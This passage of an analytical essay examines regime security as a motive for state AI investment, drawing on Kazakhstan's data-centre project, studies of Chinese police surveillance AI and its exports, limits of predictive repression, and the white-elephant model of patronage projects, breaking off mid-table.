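# Regime security as a driver of state-led AI acceleration

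## What regime security means and how it could drive AI programmes

Regime security is the safety of the people and institutions in power in a country, as distinct from the safety of the country or its population. The same threat often endangers all three, as when a foreign army invades. But an honest election or an ambitious general may endanger only the government.

Many governments now put public money, land and electricity into artificial intelligence (AI). They usually cite growth, defence or independence from foreign suppliers as their reasons, but some may push AI mainly because it helps their rulers stay in power. If so, those rulers would consider a programme that did this a success even if it lost money and added little to the country's defences.

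Economic motives and regime security could each explain why Kazakhstan's government is building Data Center Valley, a large computing campus in the country's northeast. As of August 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley* coverage, the first 50-megawatt facility was due to open in June 2027, and plans for the whole site ran to as much as one gigawatt. An American company, Firebird, and the chipmaker NVIDIA have joined the project. *Kazakhstan Data Center Valley Attracts Firebird and NVIDIA Partnership* (Pokidaev, 2026) puts the investments at up to $10 billion. An economist sees an oil exporter looking for something else to sell, while a student of authoritarian politics sees contracts to hand out, a project that displays the leadership's foresight and a famous foreign partner to stand beside.

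### Whose security?

Theories of international politics have mostly treated the state as a single actor whose enemies are abroad. Their central puzzle is the security dilemma, which Krickovic describes in *Catalyzing conflict*: each state tries to make itself safer, the others see this as a threat, and the resulting competition makes conflict more likely. Brian Job (1992) applied the problem to conflict within states in *The Insecurity Dilemma*, a collection of essays on what its contributors called the Third World. State authorities there define national security as the security of the regime, which sets it against the demands of ethnic, social and religious groups. The government arms itself against part of its own population, which then has even less reason to support it, and the government rightly feels no safer. A textbook chapter, *Regime Security*, describes a similar "regime insecurity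 loop", using the Assad government in Syria as its example, and links it to regimes that cannot or will not protect everyone.

Job's volume also finds a logic behind repression, though a short-sighted one, since it improves rulers' chances of surviving the near future. For rulers with such a short horizon, a data centre that takes ten years to pay for itself is a poor investment unless the announcement brings an immediate benefit.

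In 1991, Steven David turned the same observation into a theory of foreign policy. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will align against whichever other state threatens them. David argued that the leaders of weak states instead balance against all threats to their own rule, both domestic and foreign, which he called "omnibalancing". By his count, at least 183 coups succeeded in the Third World between 1945 and mid-1985 and another 174 failed, and foreigners played a significant part in only about a tenth of them. David argues, for example, that the Ethiopian ruler Mengistu Haile Mariam aligned with the Soviet Union to stay in power; Mengistu's Marxism faded as Soviet support did. David was explaining alliances, not technology, but his theory extends easily to AI, because a government that buys chips from a great power may also gain that power's protection.

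In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik describes two groups a ruler has reason to fear, the excluded majority and the ruler's own allies. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between those who rule and the majority they exclude from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the conflict between a dictator and the allies (generals, party bosses, old families) without whom no dictator can govern. Both conflicts are dangerous because no independent authority can enforce a bargain among the parties, and violence is always available as the last resort.

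Svolik then counted how dictators fall. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means, and for 303 of them it is clear how. Regime insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. On these figures, dictators face far more danger from regime insiders than from the public.

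The count excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under established rules. It also records only the threats that succeeded, and uprisings may be rare on the list because rulers work hard to prevent them. In practice, the two dangers can overlap. Svolik's example of a popular uprising is Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian dictator whose rally of about 100,000 people turned on him in December 1989. He fell because the army refused to keep using force against the population.

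Rulers use different means to manage the public and other members of the elite, and AI programmes can provide both. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, list repression, censorship, surveillance and public spending as the means by which autocrats stay in power, and note that the spending can either persuade the general public or buy off a narrow elite. Facial-recognition purchases are a form of surveillance. A white elephant, meaning a project that costs society more than it returns, can buy off elites who receive the contracts. Judging by Svolik's numbers, these contracts may matter at least as much to a ruler's survival as the surveillance does.

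A government is insecure if it has reason to fear losing power, whether through a coup, a revolt, the defection of its elite, electoral defeat or foreign pressure. This includes elected governments. Soldiers overthrew Chile's elected president in 1973, though elected governments more often lose power because a coalition partner leaves or voters reject them. The stakes are usually lower for elected leaders, because a defeated prime minister can go home and may return to office. Courts, auditors and newspapers also make it harder for them to pursue self-serving projects. The stakes are higher for leaders who expect to be prosecuted after leaving office.

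Democracies also use AI systems with features that can assist authoritarian practices. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, from first idea to current use. It found such features in democracies and autocracies alike, including police access to pooled administrative data and human oversight that exists mainly on paper. The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because public documents about them exist, so it cannot show how common these features are.

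### What a ruler can claim

Ruling by force alone takes a lot of resources, and even a dictator needs guards who believe in something. This explains the interest in legitimacy, the belief among the governed that the existing political institutions are the proper ones for their society. Nobody can measure legitimacy well where people are afraid to answer. *How Do Non-Democratic Regimes Claim Legitimacy?* (von Soest and Grauvogel, 2015) surveyed country experts, and about a fifth of them said it was impossible to determine how much people really accepted the regimes. The survey therefore covered claims to legitimacy, which rulers make in public and outsiders can record.

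A regime that bases its legitimacy on performance claims to deliver things like wages, security and roads. The claim can be true, but von Soest and Grauvogel also count cases in which a regime claims achievements without any real improvement. An AI programme can support either kind of claim. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that a non-democratic state that bases its right to rule on economic growth is in danger when growth fails.

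Ideology supplies a second kind of claim, an explanation of why the political order is right. A national language model can fit easily into nationalism, the most common form, or into high modernism, James Scott's name for the confidence that experts with state power can redesign society from a central plan. Tradition, one of the sociologist Max Weber's three grounds for legitimate authority, rests on long-established custom, as in a hereditary monarchy. AI does not directly strengthen custom, but a dynasty may want to show that it can modernise without giving up power.

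Von Soest and Grauvogel describe how rulers use their country's international role, including recognition abroad, to justify their government to its own citizens. The Times of Central Asia's *NVIDIA* page reports that in September 2026 Kazakhstan's AI ministry announced that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would speak with the minister in Astana the next month, at the close of an official "AI Month". Such an event can bring in investors, and it also lets the government show Kazakhs that a major chipmaker takes it seriously.

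Rulers seldom rely on one claim to legitimacy. In the survey, which drew on 40 expert assessments of 12 post-Soviet countries up to 2010, rulers presented themselves above all as guardians of their citizens' material well-being. Those in Central Asia also leaned heavily on nationalism, the leader's personal qualities and the founding of the state. These assessments predate the AI boom and rest on two or more experts per country. They show that a prosperity project tied to a leader's name already had an audience before the data centres were built.

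### Chips, watts and models

AI systems run on specialised chips, and data centres house thousands of these chips and keep them powered and cool. The chips' processing power is called compute. Engineers measure it in arithmetical operations, but few owners publish those figures, so outsiders use substitutes. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses the reported investment in each project. Governments and builders more often quote electrical power, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. More power generally means more chips in use, but announced capacity runs no chips until it is built, so it needs to be listed separately from operating capacity.

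Chips are used both to train models from data and to run the finished models. Engineers call the second use inference, and it includes answering a question or matching a face. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes enormous compute. A face-matching system takes far less, but it needs cameras, identity records and police. A state can be strong in one of these areas and have no capability in the other, so saying that a government is "accelerating AI" means little without specifying which kind of AI.

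### Three other reasons to build

Most official accounts put profit and growth first. In *Kazakhstan's AI Strategy* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026), the country's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, describes starting with energy and computing infrastructure, then building up through chips and cloud services. *Data Center Valley Is More Than AI* (Kemelova, 2026) likewise treats the campus as a bet on economic diversification. A government with this motive would likely look for paying tenants before it starts building, and lose interest if they don't come.

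If military and technological rivalry drives a programme instead, its spending should follow the rival's, and revenue should matter little. Karpa and colleagues trace a large Chinese state programme to March 2016, when software from the London laboratory DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game invented in China. They cite a comparison with America's reaction to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. Wounded pride and strategic alarm are hard to separate in such reactions. Krickovic argues that domestic vulnerability, especially in states that lack legitimacy at home, can itself set off security competition abroad. A real rivalry may therefore stem from a government's fear for its own survival.

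The remaining motive is fear of foreign dependence. Its slogan is "sovereign AI", meaning data centres, models or data that a state owns or controls, or claims to. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it more strictly, as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough operational autonomy over them, and adds that such control comes in degrees. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides it into data, compute, models and norms. The fear has some basis. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4, an American model, described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contrary to Seoul's position, and that this spurred Korean efforts to build models at home.

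Sovereign AI projects may not make a country independent of foreign powers. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. A foreign government may still have power over a project that is built locally but run by a foreign company. The estimate is rough because no operator could be found for more than half the projects, but it is a reason to check who runs a project described as sovereign. Yew and colleagues note that firms now sell "sovereign" AI as a product, which lets governments signal commitment to independence while still depending on American suppliers. They also note that other scholars have seen the term used to disguise ambitions for tighter control. A government might equally accept a foreign operator because it has no better one.

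### Four signs of a political motive

Rulers rarely write down that a project is meant to protect them, and most projects serve several purposes. Analysts can therefore judge the role of regime security by how much of a programme's size, timing and design other motives do not explain. Four observable signs can help them do this.

Timing is one sign of a political motive. If a government funds AI after riots, or after a bargain among powerful families or factions, without customer demand for more computing, politics is the more likely cause. But a well-meaning government also spends after riots, because the rioters' complaints about jobs may be justified, and every budget involves some bargaining.

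Persistence despite poor returns is another possible sign of a regime-security motive. An investor normally stops when returns fall below cost, whereas a ruler who needs to keep awarding contracts, or cannot risk admitting an error, will continue. But a government that is paying for military insurance, or that expects a new industry to lose money for its first decade, will also continue. Weighing persistence as evidence therefore requires knowing what return the government said it expected, and when.

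A project's design can also be a sign of a regime-security motive if it favours visible features, such as a grand hall and a summit, over practical ones, such as a reliable substation and trained operators. The innocent explanation is that the showpiece is advertising. A country with no reputation in computing has to attract tenants and engineers, and this could be the cheapest way to do it.

The last sign is a gap between announcement and operation that nobody corrects. The gap alone proves little, since large construction projects run late under every kind of government. *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (Kemelova, 2026) names two ordinary constraints that would be enough to explain a delay. The missing correction matters more, because investors and military planners need accurate figures, while a government that wants only applause can do without them. Earlier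 plans for Data Center Valley put a first centre of 125 megawatts in the first half of 2027. The Times of Central Asia observed that the later statement, which gave 50 megawatts in June, did not explain how the two figures were related. The smaller facility may be part of the larger one. This innocent explanation would become more likely if the government confirmed it and, once the date has passed, published how much capacity is running. It would become less likely if the government made a bigger promise instead of explaining the difference.

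## AI bought to keep political control

Of the four signs of a political motive, timing is the easiest to check for police equipment, because government contracts and news reports of riots are dated. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches the two for China and argues that facial recognition and the regime have strengthened each other. After unrest in a city, its police buy software that identifies faces in video, and further unrest becomes less likely. The companies that sold the software use the public money and access to police data to write more of it, which gives the police better products to choose from after the next protest. If every link holds, a government that cares only about its own survival can speed up AI without an industrial policy.

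### From unrest to police contracts

The economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. Censorship could distort such data, but they say that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the GDELT counts are close to those of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster outside the censors' control.

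The purchase data come from a search of 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. In 28,023 contracts, the buyer was a police force or another public security body. In one of these, from August 2018, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

They then compared each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with itself over time:

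AI purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + controls

Here i is the prefecture and t the quarter. α(t) accounts for changes across all of China in that quarter, and γ(i) for permanent differences between prefectures. The economists measured both unrest and purchases in standard deviations, a unit for how much a quantity usually varies. β was about 0.20, so one standard deviation more unrest than usual in one quarter was followed by a fifth of a standard deviation more police AI purchases in the next. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded after the following quarter.

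A booming city might have both more strikes and more money for AI, which would produce the same pattern without any political motive. The economists therefore used weather to isolate unrest that broke out partly by chance. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can keep a local crowd from gathering. They took 18 weather measures from 260 stations and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then looked only at the purchases that followed the weather-driven part of the unrest. The effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38. Weather might also affect police budgets through harvests and tax receipts, but controlling for local income and government revenue changed the results little. Weather on its own, without unrest elsewhere in the country, did not predict purchases.

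Police departments that bought AI also bought extra high-resolution cameras in the same quarter. A year later, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the recruits desk jobs. These staffing changes suggest that the departments weren't buying AI just to look busy. However, the economists infer the motive from the timing, and the buyers were local police chiefs rather than the rulers in Beijing. The purchases still relate to regime security because Beijing judges local officials on whether their districts stay free of unrest.

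### From contracts to less unrest

It would be useless to compare cities with much police AI to cities with little, since police buy it where there is trouble. So the economists used the weather again. They asked whether the kind of weather that usually brings people onto the streets still did so where the police already owned a lot of facial recognition:

unrest(i, t) = β₁ × AI stock(i, t−1) + β₂ × weather(i, t) + β₃ × weather(i, t) × AI stock(i, t−1) + controls

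Protest weather raised unrest, with β₂ at about 0.92. The interaction, β₃, was about −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI removed about a quarter of the weather's effect. Where the police had bought cameras along with the software, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the software had no detectable effect. These estimates are less solid than those for purchases. In two of the four versions, β₃ is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold.

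The placebo tests make the result credible. If well-run cities simply tended both to buy new software and to keep their residents content, AI in the city's hospitals, schools and public banks should also be associated with less unrest, but it is not. Neither past unrest nor the promotion prospects of the city's leaders changed the response to weather. However, the amount of AI a city owned was not random, as the weather was. Police who bought a lot of software may also have recruited a lot of informers in the same year, and the informers' effect would then be mistaken for the software's.

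National figures seem to show the opposite. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, as evidence that public dissent kept rising as surveillance deepened. Both findings can be true. *AI-tocracy* compares unrest with what would otherwise have happened, and grievances such as unpaid wages or seized land can lead to more protests even when each protest has become harder to organise. A ruler who looks only at the total number of protests may well conclude that the software has failed.

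### What the suppliers gained

In the last step of the loop, police contracts lead firms to innovate more. Chinese firms must register new software with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the economists could count each firm's products before and after its first "politically motivated" contract, meaning one with a public security agency in a prefecture that had more unrest than the median in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, these firms had produced about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Before the contract, the firms' output had followed the same trend as other firms'.

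The likely reason is that suppliers get street video and identity photographs that no private company could collect. A program trained on this data to track faces in a crowd can also track shoppers in a mall. To separate the effect of data from the benefits of government connections, the economists compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same troubled places. In most versions of the test, the police contracts led to significantly more software. Police contracts that followed unrest helped commercial products at least as much as those from quiet times, and firms without contracts were not worse off. The split between government and commercial products is rough, because an algorithm sorted them by customer with a median accuracy of 72%.

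The winners also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though only about 1% of the firms with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

Beraja and colleagues think the loop supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive power and part of the AI industry's growth. But they do not think that the industry depends mainly on repression, or that China's stability depends mainly on AI, though they add "(yet)" to the second claim.

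### Faces and frontier models

Police control the scarce input in facial recognition, which is data, and this limits how far the finding generalizes. Developers train frontier models largely on text, code and images that no police force controls, and they compete for chips, electricity and engineers. A contract with a prefecture's police supplies little of any of these. The innovation in the study was also modest, mostly improvements to an existing kind of product, which historians of technology call micro-inventions. The economists could not tell whether the move of engineers into facial recognition left other branches of AI short of staff.

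A few of the firms in the sample were units of conglomerates such as Baidu, where money and skill can move from one product to another. The technology has also changed since the contracts ended in 2019. General-purpose models can now read messages and describe what happens in a video, so police might buy them. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Weber described the Chinese system as the largest of its kind in the world and said that it was handing more and more tasks to AI. But police would have to become a large share of a frontier developer's customers before their fears could determine how fast it advances, and nothing in *AI-tocracy* suggests that they are close to this. The study is good evidence that regime security speeds up surveillance AI, but at most it suggests the same for frontier models.

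### Sales to other governments

Chinese suppliers also sell to governments that have no such industry. A follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215.

Mature democracies bought AI more often from American firms, with an average of 2.4 purchases per country, against 1.6 from Chinese firms. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more often from Chinese firms, with an average of 2.2 purchases, against 0.8 from American firms. China does not favour such governments when it sells other advanced technologies, and its foreign aid does not explain the pattern. American companies' refusal to sell to some of these governments does not explain it either. IBM, Microsoft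 and Google have all adopted restrictions, but the first dates from 2018, and China's exports already went disproportionately to autocracies before then.

The timing of purchases also suggests a political motive. In a year with one standard deviation more unrest than usual, an autocracy or weak democracy was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Mature democracies did not react to unrest in this way, and autocracies did not buy more from American firms. The estimate is at best about twice its standard error, roughly the minimum that economists call significant. It is more convincing because imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, while Chinese investment in roads and buildings did not. A government that buys surveillance AI and weapons in the same year is probably more concerned with its opponents than with managing traffic.

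The importers' elections also became less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments tightening their control both buy the software and weaken elections, and do not attribute the decline to the software itself. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The gap is large, but it would disappear if two of those five countries had been on the other side of the median.

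For foreign buyers, acceleration means deploying AI, not researching it. Carrozza and colleagues think this may matter most in countries that are only now becoming autocratic, because a government can buy in one package what China took decades to build. Their own description of China gives a reason to doubt this, since the Chinese cameras are backed by neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, which the package does not include.

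### Ten threats in a million people

Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, considers the power to suppress any protest the main danger of AI under authoritarian rule. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI has this power. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide at what score the police will act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the police catch more real opponents but also harass more harmless people, some of whom become opponents as a result. A high threshold avoids this, but the police then miss conspirators.

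The choice is hard because people who could threaten a government are rare. Suppose that a city has a million residents, that ten of them are real threats, and that the system is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It will flag about ten real threats. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 residents, or about 10,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is then

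(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. The police can investigate some 10,000 people to find ten, or they can ignore a list that they paid for.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong. Better software cannot make rebels more common, but it can make errors rarer, and the results change quickly:

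| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

With the system in the last row, the police could visit all twenty people. A second check that was as accurate as the first and made different mistakes would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100. But two programs that use the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes, and human checkers are slow, so the police would lose the speed they bought the software for.

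The better argument for the dilemma is that people change their behavior once they learn what the system looks for. They leave their phones at home, wear masks and invent new slang, so a program trained on past dissidents misses current ones. A police force also could never confirm that its system was 99.999% accurate with only ten real cases to test it on.

Identifying someone after the event is easier than prediction, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does it well when the police already have a suspect. Everyone in a photograph of a protest was there, so the police need only names, though a search through 30 million records will turn up some look-alikes. This is probably why *AI-tocracy* could find an effect on unrest even if prediction works badly. The two works mostly cover different uses of AI.

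How much false alarms harm a ruler depends on what follows from them. A phone call from the police does little harm, but China's pandemic "health codes" did more, because a phone app that turned red could confine its owner at home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on December 7 Beijing lifted most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings from strict to loose "threshold whiplash". The evidence from this case is mixed, because three years of lockdowns would have made people angry without any app, and the economy was suffering too.

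### Censors with too little to read

A ruler who punishes dissent stops hearing what people think, a problem that censorship software shares with older forms of censorship. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) gives this as the reason authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls and accept petitions.

The political scientist Eddie Yang (not the David Yang who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*) asked whether machine learning can solve this problem. A censorship program learns from examples of what people write. Where people are afraid, they avoid or disguise forbidden content, and earlier censors have already deleted much of the rest, so more effective repression leaves the program less to learn from. Yang called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and tested it in an experiment with data on censorship in China. According to the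 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprinted, the AI became less accurate as prior censorship and repression increased. The loss was worse during crises, and adding more data did not easily fix it.

The result for crises matters most to a ruler. An inaccurate filter is a nuisance in calm times, but in a crisis people begin to say what they had kept to themselves, and the filter's training data contains few examples of such speech.

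Data from democracies offers a partial remedy. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, points out that such data can improve AI for repression because people in democracies write more freely. Known phrases are also easy to block. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that after a clip spread of China's leader, Xi Jinping, speaking of immortality, discussion of the phrase "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about the clip, and it never arrived. By then the censors knew what to look for, while Yang's experiment bears more on what they do not yet know.

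### Who carries out the orders

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that AI has improved surveillance much more than enforcement. A camera can show the police that a crowd is forming, but rulers still depend on people to disperse it, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Ceauşescu, for example, fell even though he knew where the crowd was.

Iran has used both AI surveillance and lethal force to keep political control. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests, which began in 2022, the government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the dress code. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that FindFace, a facial-recognition product of the Russian company NtechLab, has also appeared in the country. Women continued to appear in public without the hijab. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined protests across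 all 31 provinces in January 2026, the largest since 1979. The government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

The government had bought the cameras to enforce a dress code. They did not prevent the uprising, though they may have helped the police find protesters afterwards. In the end, the government relied on armed men who obeyed orders, some of them foreigners with no neighbours among the protesters.

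Rulers might therefore want AI more for watching their own staff than for watching the public, since insiders are the greater danger by Svolik's count. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) starts from the familiar problem that able subordinates are dangerous and loyal ones are often incompetent, so dictators choose loyalty and get a badly run state. AI seems to offer a way out, either by monitoring subordinates or by replacing them. Monitoring could, for instance, flag a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on an informer who has his own interests. As the title suggests, Gunitsky doubts that either approach will go smoothly. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more worried. Officials who delay, leak and refuse have long quietly protected democracy, and Nagawa expects autocrats with AI surveillance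 to find and remove them.

Searching for rare threats also produces many false alarms when the suspects are the ruler's own officers. If ten of 100,000 officers are plotting and the system is again 99% accurate, it will flag about 1,000 loyal officers along with the ten. Arresting them all would damage the army and give the remaining officers a reason to plot. Ordinary disobedience is easier to catch because it is more common and leaves records, such as a permit not issued or a file sent to a journalist, so Nagawa's fear seems better founded than the hope of a coup detector. Software can take over much of a censor's reading, but soldiers are harder to replace, and the technicians who run the system become insiders the ruler has to trust.

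### Fear of a system that errs

These failures might matter little if people don't know about them. A program can be wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags and still keep a city's residents at home if they believe it sees everything. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, so that inmates would behave because a guard might be watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that the fear is real and gives rulers more obedience than the technology could enforce. They call this the "panopticon bluff".

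*AI-tocracy* fits this view in part. The paper cannot separate the effect of arrests from that of deterrence, and co-author Martin Beraja described the technology to Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, as "effective in chilling unrest". But extra cameras alone did not reduce unrest, as they should have if the appearance of surveillance were enough. The software had to be there as well, although few residents can have known which cameras were connected to it. This suggests that the police acted on the matches, perhaps by visiting people, and that word got around, so the appearance of surveillance seems to deter unrest only when there is some real enforcement.

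This obedience can also mislead the ruler, because frightened people pretend to be loyal and the government mistakes the pretence for support. They may lose their fear quickly when they see the system fail, as it did with an arbitrary red code in Henan and with women walking unveiled past the cameras in Tehran. Psychologists have found that people trust an algorithm less after watching it make mistakes, though they did not study people who risked prison for distrusting it. Carrozza and colleagues add that constant surveillance may erode trust in the government, and that people with less trust protest more. Steve Feldstein, whose 2019 survey of surveillance AI was the starting point for the trade data above, argues in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that the technology gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists to organise and expose corruption.

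### Buying after a failure

A government that fears for its survival may buy more software after a disappointing purchase, whereas a private company would usually cancel the contract. *AI-tocracy* suggests a reason. The police buy AI after unrest, so software that fails to stop the unrest leaves them a reason to buy again, which perfect software would remove. The paper's estimates fit this explanation, since unrest led to about as much new buying when the economists accounted for how much AI the police already had.

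Failure is also easy to explain away. A salesman can say that the software needed better cameras, or the cameras better software, and may be right, since the two together did far more than either alone. When people change their slang, the program needs retraining, which means another contract. A local official who orders equipment the week after a riot can point to the order as proof of having acted, however the equipment performs later. And a ruler who relies partly on the bluff cannot easily switch the system off, because people would notice.

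Governments also have reasons to cut back on surveillance. Police budgets run out, and an official who has to answer 10,000 false alarms may quietly raise the threshold or stop looking at the list. Beijing gave up the health codes' restrictions when they became too costly, though the police went on detaining people who had joined the protests. The Iranian government's use of gunfire doesn't necessarily mean that it will buy fewer cameras. Trade figures show governments importing weapons and surveillance AI in the same troubled years, which suggests that they don't treat one as a replacement for the other.

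When surveillance AI fails to prevent unrest, governments probably buy more of it, at least while they have the money, but the evidence is indirect. The procurement records in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019. The blank-paper protests of November 2022 would allow a direct test, because they broke out in some Chinese cities and not in others, and existing surveillance had plainly failed to stop them. The contracts that police in those cities signed in the first half of 2023 would show whether they ordered more of the same software or spent the money on officers.

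## Loss-making projects as payments to supporters

A government may also keep paying for a failing project so that certain people keep receiving the money. *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik 2017, a corrected version of their 2005 paper) argues that a politician may even choose a project because it loses money, since a profitable one would win him less loyalty.

### Known losers in Zambia and Ghana

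Many theories explain why poor countries invest too little, but Robinson and Torvik wanted to explain why some invested heavily and gained so little from it. Under Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader after independence, the country's capital stock grew by 80% between 1960 and 1965, and the state did most of the investing. One of its projects was a shoe factory in Kumasi, in the middle of the country. The hides were to travel more than 500 miles from a meat factory in the north to a tannery in the south, the leather 200 miles back to Kumasi, and the shoes 200 miles south again to customers around Accra.

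An earlier version of the paper, Robinson and Torvik (2002), also describes a cannery at Wenchi that was meant to process 7,000 tons of mangoes a year, reportedly several times the world trade in mango products. The government built it even though its own report had noted a year earlier that the local supply came from a few trees scattered in the bush, and that new trees take five to seven years to bear fruit.

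Zambia's Industrial Development Corporation, INDECO, made similar choices. It built a battery factory in the town of Mansa even though a feasibility study had found that the factory would be uneconomic. It started a maize mill at Chingola without a study and abandoned another mill, at Kitwe, that planners had evaluated. Its rural brickworks were so far from building sites that builders switched to concrete blocks.

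Robinson and Torvik rule out incompetence because both governments had economic advisers who did the calculations. The studies show that officials knew the projects would lose money, though a minister may have thought the officials too timid. INDECO also chose some sites to create jobs outside the cities, which could be an honest regional policy. The evidence for a political motive is more direct in Ghana, where, according to an economist whom Robinson and Torvik quote, party functionaries received the new enterprises as private fiefs and used them to give patronage to relatives, friends and supporters.

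### Why a promise of cash fails

Paying supporters in cash would be cheaper than building them a loss-making factory. Robinson and Torvik model why a politician might build the factory anyway. Their model has one election and two politicians, each tied to one of two equally large regions. Each politician cares about incomes in his region, but cares more about his own income. Before the election he can promise his supporters money or lower taxes. Afterwards he has no further election to win and prefers to keep the money. Voters foresee this and ignore the promise.

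A factory is different because it already exists on election day. The incumbent has paid for the building, and the winner decides only whether to keep it open. Let P be the profit from running it, which is negative if it makes a loss, and G the income it brings the incumbent's supporters. He values each unit of their income at a, which is less than one. The rival does not value it at all. After the election,

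the incumbent keeps the factory open if P + aG ≥ 0

the rival keeps it open if P ≥ 0

If the factory makes a running profit, either politician would keep it open. The supporters get their income whoever wins, so the factory gives them no reason to vote for the incumbent who built it. If it makes a loss smaller than aG, only the incumbent would keep it open. The supporters then have a reason to vote for him, because they lose G if he is voted out. A factory that loses more than aG wins no votes, because everyone can see that the incumbent would close it too.

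Without such a project, the incumbent wins half the time. With one,

chance of staying in power = 0.5 + hG

where h is larger if voters care more about income and less about everything else. Suppose that the factory costs C to build and that holding office is worth R, which economists call the rents of office. In the 2002 version, building a loss-making factory is then worth

hGR + (0.5 + hG)(P + aG) − C

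to the incumbent. The first term is the extra chance of keeping office multiplied by what office is worth, and it can outweigh a large economic loss.

### A simplified example

In an invented example, a project costs 12 to build and brings the ruler's supporters 10, which he values at half, or 5. Holding office is worth 200 to him, and each unit of supporters' income at stake adds 0.01 to his chance of staying in power, which starts at 0.5. The example leaves out what supporters earn during construction, which the corrected paper counts.

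If the project then loses 4 in the one year considered, the ruler would keep it and a successor would close it, so the ruler's chance of survival rises to 0.6. The project is worth 0.6 × (5 − 4) + 0.1 × 200 − 12 = 8.6 to him. Society gets 10 − 4 − 12 = −6, or −12 if a successor closes it. A project that earns 6 would be better for society, at 6 + 10 − 12 = 4. But any successor would keep it, so it adds nothing to the ruler's chances, and he gets the profit only if he survives. It is worth 0.5 × 6 + 5 − 12 = −4 to him.

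| Running profit | Who would keep it open | Ruler's survival chance | Worth to the ruler | Worth to society if the project runs as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | Nobody | 0.5 | −12 | −12 |
| −4 | Only the ruler | 0.6 | 8.6 | −6 |
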